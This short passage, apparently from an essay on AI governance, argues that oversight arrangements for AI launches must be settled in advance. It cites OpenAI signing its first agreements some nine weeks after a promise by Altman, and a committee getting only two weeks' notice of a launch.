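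These arrangements have to be in place before anyone needs them. OpenAI signed its first agreements about nine weeks after Altman's promise, and a committee that learns of a launch two weeks beforehand has no time to negotiate.
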